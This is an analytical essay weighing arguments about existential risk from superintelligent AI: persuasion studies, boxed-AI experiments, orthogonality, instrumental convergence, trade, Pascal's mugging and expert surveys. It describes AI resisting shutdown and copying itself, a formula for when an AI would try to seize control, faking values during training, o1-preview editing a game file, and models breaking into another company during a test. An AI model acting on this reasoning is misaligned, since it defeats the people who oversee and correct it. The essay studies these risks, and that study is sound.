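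Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both. Simon reports its estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Producing an argument with AI is almost free, but someone still has to pay to reach the voter.

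Reaching people is hard. CBS News reports that one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million AI-powered texts before the US midterm elections of November 2026 and got about 35,000 conversations. If each text went to a different voter, only 1.2% of those voters had a conversation. Even if each conversation moved the voter by 13 points, the average shift among everyone texted would be 0.15 points.

The economist and blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the election results and found none. Republicans paid for about 90% of the $187 million spent on AI-generated advertisements, yet Democrats beat the polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversation, since most of the money went on advertisements, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling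 did not seem to sway* reports that three China-linked networks of accounts got most of their attention from their own circles. Experts quoted in the article warned that some operations may have gone undetected, and the most skilful ones would be the hardest to find.

### Is there a ceiling?

Defenders of the asymmetry argument can reply that it concerns agents much smarter than people, which the models in these experiments were not. Nobody could have predicted modern advertising by studying how chimpanzees influence one another. David Rand, a senior author of two large studies of AI and voters, also regards the limit as an open question. In Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), he says future work could look for the "upper limit" of how far AI can change minds.

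Yudkowsky tried to show in 2002 that even a human can persuade someone who is determined to refuse. He played an AI locked in a computer and, through text alone, tried to talk another person, who played the guard, into letting him out. He won the first two games and one of three later ones. He has never released the transcripts, so nobody else can tell what worked. The rules required the guard to keep talking for two hours, whereas a real guard could leave the room.

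However, Rand's studies also suggest that persuasion depends a lot on the listener. Similar chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, but moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points.

Persuasion has a provable limit when the listener's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose that someone guards 1,000 boxed AIs, of which 100 are safe to release, and lets one out only when at least 95% sure that it is safe. If the guard is well calibrated, at least 95% of the AIs released are safe. Since only 100 are safe, the guard can release at most 105, and at most 5 of the 900 dangerous ones get out, however clever they are. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out limits of this kind in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

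Like the one-time pad, this protects people only as long as its conditions hold. To stay calibrated, a guard must correctly allow for how an AI chooses what to tell them, and a much smarter AI might choose in ways the guard can't imagine. The guard could instead distrust everything the AIs say and release none of them, which is safe but gives up the 100 good ones.

Ordinary people can become more resistant to persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation helped. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less easily persuaded when they knew that the chatbot meant to change their minds. Knowing only that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to help. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from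 believing*, describes an experiment in which such labels made no difference, even though most of the roughly 1,500 participants believed the labels. It is more useful to know what the speaker wants, which a hostile AI would try to hide.

An AI that wanted power wouldn't have to persuade everyone, though. It might need only one engineer with the right password, and it could approach thousands. But any of them might report it. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of agreeing to help and a 1% chance of reporting the AI, and one report is enough to stop it. Then the chance that it finds a helper before someone reports it is at most 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, no matter how many people it approaches. To do better, the AI would have to be more convincing or choose people who are less likely to report it.

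An AI could also make requests that nobody would think to report. Neither a contractor who installs a server for the usual fee nor a laboratory that tests AI-designed proteins needs to change any beliefs. Much of what an AI needed from people might be ordinary paid work, which a limit on its ability to persuade wouldn't restrict.

People can also stop dealing with an AI that gets too good at influencing them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* thought that if an AI trader began to win everything, the world would close the stock markets. That would be expensive but possible, whereas a hospital or an army would find it much harder to stop listening to an AI that it relied on for every decision. The AI would have a strong reason to make itself that useful first.

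## How stronger agents treat weaker ones

An AI that could overpower people might never do it. A surgeon could easily kill a patient under anaesthetic, but patients worry more about mistakes than about being killed deliberately. According to Premise 7, only a much smarter agent's own goals would restrain it, so the danger depends on what those goals are likely to be.

### Ants, bees and dodos

People who clear ground for a house often destroy anthills. They have nothing against ants, but they want the land and don't care enough about the ants to build elsewhere. Defenders of the asymmetry argument think an AI might treat humans the same way. In an example that Bostrom introduced and Yudkowsky made famous, a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it can use people's atoms to make them even though it doesn't hate people.

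But an indifferent machine is dangerous only if it also seeks something that people have or does something that happens to harm them. People are as indifferent to most plankton as they are to ants, but building houses kills ants and doesn't harm plankton in the middle of the ocean.

The "parable of the bees" imagines that the cleverest bees of 10,000 BC foresee the rise of humans and warn that humans may exterminate bees. They are right about humans' power but overlook pollination, which gives humans a reason to keep bees alive. The lesson is that unequal agents usually cooperate (people and bees), avoid each other (swimmers and jellyfish), or ignore each other. Even natural enemies can get along. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating the young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. According to the argument, more power needn't change this, because it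 makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as extermination.

A stronger species can wipe out a weaker one without planning to. Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, and within about a century the dodo was extinct, largely because of the rats, pigs and other animals that ships brought. Counting peaceful relations between species is misleading, because most species have little that humans want. Mammals that need the same land as humans have done much worse, and humans and their livestock now make up more than nine tenths of all mammals by weight. Greater power does make it easier to avoid a rival, but avoidance leaves the rival with land that the stronger side could take by exterminating it.

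Bees show that being useful can protect a weaker species, but the stronger species decides how the weaker one is treated. Chickens are so useful to humans that more than 20 billion are alive at any time, yet most of those raised for meat are slaughtered at a few weeks old.

### Can any mind have any goal?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is plausible under this definition because the skills that help an agent cure malaria would also help it count the grains of sand on a beach.

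One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and therefore do it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire might outweigh any moral belief, or a very intelligent agent might never form the belief. The agent's mind might also be so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs and desires.

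Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't do much. Setting such goals aside, he argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient agent could pursue. They must also believe that a human society with huge resources and a million years could not build an efficient agent with that goal, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong rightly finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

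But this shows only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. To support Premise 7, we also need some idea of how likely such a machine is, and people who build AI don't choose its goals at random. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't address how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal, and Armstrong concludes that it is mainly a warning for designers.

Bostrom also claims, more worryingly, that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This claim was more convincing in 2012 than it is now that AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Grace compares learning values to learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, and a philosopher listing human values may leave out the dislike of boredom, but an AI trained on photographs of faces almost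 never makes that kind of mistake. If machines learn values as well as they learn faces, their values may be close to ours. However, Grace accepts that a machine might learn to fake the right values during training while having quite different ones, and nobody knows how close to ours a machine's values would need to be.

### Petersen's ethical paperclip machine

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen uses Bostrom's own assumptions to argue that a superintelligence might well be ethical.

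Petersen starts with the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to work out the rest of its goal. It can't do this by checking against a deeper goal, because that would then be its real final goal. Petersen concludes that it must look for coherence by adjusting its possible goals, beliefs and plans until they fit together.

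A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. But software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and its descendant. A shared purpose connects them. Petersen extends this connection backwards to the machine's designers, who are its predecessors. The machine would therefore interpret its goal in light of theirs, and they wanted useful paperclips. There is no sharp line between their goals and other people's either, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

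The backward step is the weakest. Many people know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led their ancestors to have children, and they still use contraception. Unlike a designer, natural selection has no intentions, but a daughter who knows exactly what career her parents planned for her can still choose another. Coherence doesn't rule out bad goals either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

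Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. His argument also doesn't cover machines whose goals are simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many copies as possible of one exactly described paperclip.

### The chess robot

A machine can come into conflict with people without having an evil goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explains that the robot would resist being turned off because its goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off.

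*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains the other drives similarly. A better algorithm would improve every later game, so the chess robot has a reason to improve itself. If someone changed its goal, its later actions would serve the new one, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. Energy, matter and computing time would help it play more or better chess.

Omohundro also expects such machines to make their preferences consistent, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel between the three cities forever without ending up better off.

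Bostrom developed these ideas into the instrumental convergence thesis. He points out that even a machine that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. He also warns that a machine might cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goals, and then take a "sinister turn".

That turn would come when the machine expects to achieve more by trying to seize control than by cooperating. If a failed attempt would achieve nothing, this happens when its chance of success is greater than *V*/*W*, where *V* is how much of its goal it expects to achieve by cooperating and *W* is how much it would achieve by seizing control. If the pi machine expects to calculate a trillion digits by cooperating, and a thousand trillion by seizing the world's computers, it would gain from trying at any chance above 0.1%. But if its goal were only a trillion digits,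 and it had a 99% chance of getting them peacefully, it would need a chance of success above 99%. So a machine with a limited goal can be much safer than one that always wants more, but its safety depends on how likely it is to achieve that goal by cooperating.

Bostrom names other exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for machines that have no easy way to acquire resources, or that have rivals as powerful as themselves.

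*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes a more basic objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves its programmers gave it to search, so by definition the program cannot pursue that goal by acting on the wider world. This is true of an ordinary chess engine, however much computing it has, but not of every system that plays chess. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, edited the game file.

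Grace makes a subtler objection. The argument assumes that a machine with a goal will take every good opportunity to advance it, but a machine can work towards a goal without doing that. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would never invent a strange new way to tidy the house, or try to stop its owner from selling it. Machines with inconsistent preferences might also fail to become consistent. For example, a machine might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it lowers the value it places on oranges to match pears, its preferences still form a circle.

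Machines may also care mainly about the near future. Someone who wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time building a fortune to invest in better chess. Customers might prefer less ambitious machines, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

This weakens the claim that almost any goal leads to a grab for power. But businesses also want AI that can finish long projects without supervision, and a system that only follows a list of rules is bad at that. Humans drove the dodo to extinction even though they aren't consistent maximisers either.

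### "Not automatically nice"

In 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the case for worrying about AI he rejected. Caplan accepted instrumental convergence and agreed that AIs aren't "automatically nice". But he called "not automatically nice" a "flimsy reason to worry", because no species is automatically nice, including humans. In his view, Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a serious chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. He also thought a greater role for AI might make nuclear politics a little safer, because human error and passion have been so dangerous there.

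A reader pointed out that Caplan had already agreed to more than he seemed to realise, since the paperclip machine in Yudkowsky's account of instrumental convergence is dangerous by accident, without any help from a malevolent government. But Caplan also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that AIs might quickly become far more capable than people, which makes his position more consistent. Strangers aren't automatically nice, yet we live safely among millions of them because none is strong enough to rob everyone else. If AIs never get very far ahead of us, we can probably live among them too. So the disagreement is about how powerful AIs will become. If they do get far ahead, Caplan's comparison with humans gives little comfort, since, as another reader noted, people are nice to one another partly because they need one another.

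Someone else in the discussion quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very smart AIs to be interested mostly in one another. He observed that people haven't wiped out ants, which he said still weigh about as much in total as all humans. A 2022 estimate puts the figure at only about a fifth of the human total, but ants are still abundant. A commenter replied that ants do useful work and that people might be the only threat to a superintelligence's existence. Ants don't threaten human existence, so people have never had that reason to wipe them out.

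### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Grace (2023) thinks that ants could do useful work for humans, and that people overlook this when they say a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue to a crack in a wall or leave the kitchen when asked. Grace guesses that a colony of a million could sweep up the crumbs in a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. People can't force ants to do this work, and they can't hire them because ants can't understand the offer. An AI could talk to humans, so at least that obstacle would disappear. However, AI may eventually be able to do everything that people can, whereas people can't do everything that ants can.

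Trade can still benefit both sides in that case. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817 with the principle of comparative advantage. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person and an AI each use energy, measured in joules, to make hamburgers and cat videos:

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per video | Hamburgers given up to make one video |
|---|---|---|---|
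| Person | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| AI | 5 | 20 | 4 |

The AI needs far less energy than the person to make either a hamburger or a video. But with the energy each needs to make a video, the AI could make four hamburgers and the person only one, so both gain if the person trades each video for more than one hamburger but fewer than four. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, they spend 10,000 joules on the video and get hamburgers that would have taken them 20,000 joules to make. The AI spends 10 joules making those hamburgers, instead of 20 making the video itself.

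This means that people would still have something to sell, but they might not earn enough from it to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that there are fewer horses than there used to be. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs in 1960, but for most farmers the work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

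People might have the same problem. Feeding one person takes very roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland. Solar panels on that land could supply an average of about 20 kilowatts, or 200 times the power a human body uses. If machines could do more valuable work with that power than the person could, the person couldn't afford to rent the land. But someone who owned the land could rent it to the machines and live on the income.

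*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives several reasons why humans may do better than horses. People can use new technology, and AI may not be a perfect substitute for them. They also own the AI systems, so they can spend the profits on one another's services. The last reason is the most important, but it holds only if people remain the owners.

Ricardo's principle doesn't guarantee that stronger agents will trade with weaker ones. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's example of Europeans arriving in America, who could gain by trading with the Native Americans but could gain more by taking their land. Suppose the stronger side would gain *T* from trade, and would gain *R* but lose *C* by taking the weaker side's property. It does better by taking the property when *R* − *C* is greater than *T*. *R* is tiny for ants, which own almost nothing that people want,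 but large for humans, who have a whole planet. In a later review of the piece, its author adds that a superintelligence might also force people to work.

Some people hope that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because it is such a small part of what the superintelligence could have. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replies that the same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that billionaires don't give $77 to everyone who asks. The Earth would be worth sparing as a trading partner only if it could produce more with its sunlight than the superintelligence could.

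How much an agent must spend to take things also matters. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2018), models an economy in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. A paperclip AI begins with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. If each increase in strength lets it seize more than it spent on that increase, it keeps getting stronger until it has everything.

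Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on another AI that specialises in the task. An AI that specialised in gaining power would keep whatever it seized, so the paperclip AI would face the same control problem humans face, and would not switch the specialist on. This is an ingenious reason for hope, but it fails if the paperclip AI can gain power by itself or build a specialist that shares its goal.

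### Law instead of values

If people's safety depends on keeping their property, perhaps they should worry more about whether AIs respect the law than about what AIs want. The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, compares the arrival of capable robots to moving abroad. Someone choosing a new country would want to prosper there without fear of theft or violence. They wouldn't look for a country where the people were weak and stupid, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Once robots became vastly more capable than people, humans would be more like retired immigrants, with few skills to sell but savings to live on. Hanson thinks they could be comfortable as long as the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves.

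*Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings could support many descendants if property rights were secure. At 3% interest above inflation, $10,000 grows to about $192,000 in a century. But a single confiscation in that time would leave the descendants with nothing.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that AIs could have laws that didn't protect humans. People never respected the property rights of dodos, and until fairly recently they often didn't respect those of people from other cultures.

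Guive replies in *The case for AI property rights* that robbing the weak makes every other owner afraid of being next. Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, not counting federal property, and the other 49 states could change the law and take it. They don't, partly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. AIs might spare humans for the same reason. But in the 19th century the United States took vast amounts of Native American land while protecting the settlers' titles to it, and people kept investing. Owners feel safe if they are sure they belong to the protected group, and it would be easy to tell an AI from a human.

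In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then gain from many small deals, and would lose those gains by fighting. Suppose each round of trade is worth 2 to an AI, and after every round there is a 90% chance of another. Trade is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20, in total. If an attack would bring 10 once and end the trade, peace is the better choice. But if human work becomes so much less useful that each round is worth only 0.5, trade is worth 5 in total and attacking is the better choice. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such rights are no panacea.

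A commenter on Hanson's essay thought that law would protect people only if many AIs competed, because a single dominant one could ignore it. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that even a very good trading partner would be worth much less to people than an AI that wanted them to do well. Hanson's proposal also still requires giving machines the right goals. Another of his readers pointed out that if people can build robots that value obeying the law, they could presumably give them other values too. A machine would keep respecting property when it had nothing to fear from stealing only if that respect were among its goals.

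## Pascal's mugging and unbounded stakes

If the harm a superintelligence could do has no known upper limit, it may seem that people should guard against it however unlikely it is. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, the same kind of reasoning leads a sensible man to give his wallet to a stranger.

### The stranger's offer

People often compare risky choices by their expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, so a 10% chance of £50 has an expected value of £5.

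In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. When Pascal puts the chance that he'll keep his promise at about 1 in 1,000, the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal rightly answers that he finds such a large promise much harder to believe.

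Next the mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). They agree to count the 10 livres as one happy day, and Pascal already believes that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10^18/10^16, or 100 days, which is more than the one day he would lose, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

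Blaise Pascal argued that the infinite reward of heaven makes it reasonable to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. The mugger offers only finite rewards, so objections to infinite values don't help. The fictional Pascal seems to go wrong by assigning the same probability to every promise before he hears the offer. If he had kept lowering it as the promises grew, he might have refused.

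In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands $5 and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. One standard way of formalizing Occam's razor gives a hypothesis that takes *k* bits to write as a computer program a prior probability of about 2^−*k*. If an extra arrow takes eight bits, it makes the threat 256 times less likely but multiplies the number of victims by vastly more than 256.

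If a threat has probability *p* and would cost *L* lives, the expected loss is *E* = *p* × *L*. Suppose that a threat to 10^*n* lives has a probability of 10^(−*n*/2), which makes *E* equal to 10^(*n*/2). If someone then finds evidence that all such threats are a million times less likely, a threat with *n* = 40 still has an expected loss of 10^14 lives. A larger *n* would make up for any further evidence of this kind, short of proof that *p* is exactly zero.

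If unbounded stakes were enough reason to act, evidence from chess, weather forecasts or persuasion experiments would not matter, because it could change only the probability *p*. No evidence could weaken that argument, which would also support guarding against wizards.

### Equal and opposite stories

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Typing a random string of letters might trigger a disaster in some hidden simulation, but nobody worries about this because it might just as easily prevent one. Two opposite possibilities cancel out if they have the same stakes and the same probability.

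Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the stories about the mugger don't quite cancel. With stakes this large, even a slight imbalance matters. Suppose that paying has a 10^−12 chance of saving 10^30 lives, and a chance 0.999999 times as large of ending the same number. The two chances differ by only 10^−18, but paying would still save a trillion lives in expectation. The decision then depends on a difference in probability that nobody could estimate.

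If the list of stories never ends, the expected value may not exist. Suppose the *n*th story has a probability of 1/2^*n*, and that paying saves 2^*n* people in the odd-numbered stories and kills 2^*n* in the even-numbered ones. Each story then adds or subtracts one life from the expected number saved, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles on a value.

There are opposite scenarios for AI too. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, Kruel asked whether too much caution might threaten human survival, because a slowly developing civilization could meet a natural disaster before it had the technology to survive. Building AI too late may therefore have unbounded stakes if building it too early does.

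### 6.5 million deaths either way

Under the same post, one commenter said that a low enough probability of disaster becomes negligible beside other risks. A second replied that even an AI with a 99.9% chance of success has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second commenter argued, this was morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain, which they compared to the Holocaust. A third answered that if the AI also had a 0.2% chance of saving all of humanity, starting it would save 6.5 million lives on balance, and the guilty person would be the one who didn't start it.

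Both sums are right, but they leave out options. The first treats leaving the AI off as perfectly safe. The second allows for dangers the AI might prevent, but assumes people must start it either now or never. Others in the discussion pointed out that extra work might improve the odds, and that if every option, including doing nothing, is risky, people can only choose the least risky one.

Some invented figures show how this works:

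| Option | Chance that the AI kills everyone | Chance that something else does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never start the AI | 0 | 0.2% | 13 million |
| Start it now | 0.1% | 0 | 6.5 million |
| Start it after more safety work | 0.02% | 0.05% | 4.55 million |

Here it is best to do the safety work first. But if waiting carried a 0.1% risk instead of 0.05%, the last row would come to 7.8 million deaths, and it would be better to start now. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing how much the work would help and how dangerous the delay would be.

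Every option in the table risks the same loss, *L*, so their ranking is the same whether *L* is 6.5 billion lives or 6.5 trillion. The size of the loss matters when people decide how much money or convenience to give up for safety, but not when they choose between two options that both risk extinction.

### Ways to refuse the mugger

Yudkowsky admitted in 2007 that he had no satisfactory solution. The proposed repairs all stop the mugger, but each has a cost.

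One response is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. If Pascal thinks that nothing can be worth more than a trillion happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most 10^12/10^16, or a ten-thousandth of a day. The drawback is that extra lives count for almost nothing near the limit. Someone whose limit was equal to a trillion deaths would see hardly any difference between a disaster that killed a trillion people and one that killed a thousand times as many.

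Another repair is to be very sceptical of claims that one person can affect a vast number of others. If a single decision controls the fate of *N* people, only about one person in *N* can make such a decision. Giving the claim a starting probability of 1/*N* cancels the *N* lives at stake, however large *N* is. Robin Hanson made an early suggestion along these lines in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*. Ordinary evidence can overcome odds of one in eight billion, as it does for a president who can start a nuclear war. But no evidence could overcome odds of one in 3↑↑↑↑3, even if the mugger was telling the truth and performed miracles to prove it.

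Yudkowsky considered a similar penalty for hypotheses that take a lot of computing to simulate. He noticed that it would favour the theory that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since simulating a backdrop takes much less computing than simulating real galaxies.

The simplest way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a principled way to choose the cut-off, but concedes that the choice remains a little arbitrary. A cut-off also lets people ignore a large risk by dividing it into small ones. Suppose a power station has a 1 in 2 million chance of a meltdown each day, and its owners ignore any risk below 1 in a million. They would never act to prevent a meltdown, although the chance of one over 10,000 days is about 0.5%.

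### Eight billion lives

The asymmetry argument most resembles Pascal's mugging when its defenders count everyone who might ever live. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic.

The argument is stronger if its defenders count only people alive now. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) gives the number as 8.3 billion. A 1% chance of losing them all equals 83 million expected deaths, so the argument needs neither infinite stakes nor tiny probabilities. Governments ground airliners over much smaller risks to a few hundred passengers.

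None of the repairs defeats this version of the argument. A limit on how bad an outcome can be makes little difference unless it is so low that killing everyone counts as hardly worse than killing a fraction of them. The people who build the first superintelligence would have ordinary evidence that their decisions affect billions of others. Few people would set the cut-off for ignoring a probability as high as 1%. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects to the current use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes, a usage so broad that it would include the case for buying fire insurance.

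### Possible and likely

This defence works only if there is evidence that *p* is about 1%, and not one in a quadrillion. Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010) that showing that something scary is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely. He couldn't find a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself. In his version, if someone builds an advanced AI without a provably friendly design, it will probably improve itself very fast, and will then probably become a mind whose values leave no room for humans. Goertzel thought this made sense if you accepted the premises, which he didn't.

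Even someone who accepts both "probably" claims may not arrive at the Scary Idea. If each "probably" means 70%, the two together give 49%, which is far below "almost certainly" but far more than anyone needs to justify precautions. Goertzel's objection therefore works against people who say that disaster is nearly certain, and against those who say only that it is possible, which Pascal's mugger can also say. It doesn't work against someone with good evidence for a 5% risk.

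An argument also becomes less likely to be sound with each uncertain premise it adds. The asymmetry argument has six premises (steps 1 to 5 and step 7). If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. If each has a 60% chance, it is about 5%. These are the chances that the argument is sound, not the chances of disaster. An AI might still kill everyone even if a premise were false, and step 4 could be false on the lethal reading.

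Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the same multiplication to survival. They describe four ways humanity might survive: extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard to build, people ban it, its goals keep it from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 90% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the risk is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. If each has a 50% chance, the risk is about 6%. They conclude that anyone who thinks the risk is negligible must be unreasonably confident in these ways of surviving.

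Small probabilities reached by multiplication are also sensitive to mistaken assumptions. Suppose you give each way of surviving a 90% chance of working, but admit a 5% chance that you have misjudged the whole subject and the right figure is 50%. Your estimate of the overall risk rises from 0.01% to about 0.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that you are wrong.

### What experts estimate

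Individual estimates of the risk of an AI disaster cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says 10–20% but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". The estimates also refer to different outcomes, from extinction to a loss of control over society.

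Surveys are a little more informative. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked experts and superforecasters in May and June how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. It also asked for estimates that assumed slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the overall medians in the first two rows:

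| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Rapid" meant AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts may be more worried now, since they answered before OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

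Another large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. When the question also covered permanent disempowerment, one version produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% for a similar question put to an audience at Harvard, and suggests the figure is high partly because these people had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

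Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers suggest it isn't existential risk. This is compatible with the Grace survey's median of 5%, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. Unworried researchers may have given up on the Grace survey halfway through, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried. The calculation doesn't cover people who never started, though Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

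Knowledge of AI also differs from skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In an earlier project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while a group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. So the people who know most about AI may not have considered the arguments about AI risk, and those who have considered them most may have chosen the subject because they were already worried.

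Forecasters can't check these predictions of extinction in the usual way, because nobody would be left to score a correct one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Forecasters can at least test their judgement on smaller disasters. The median expert in the institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

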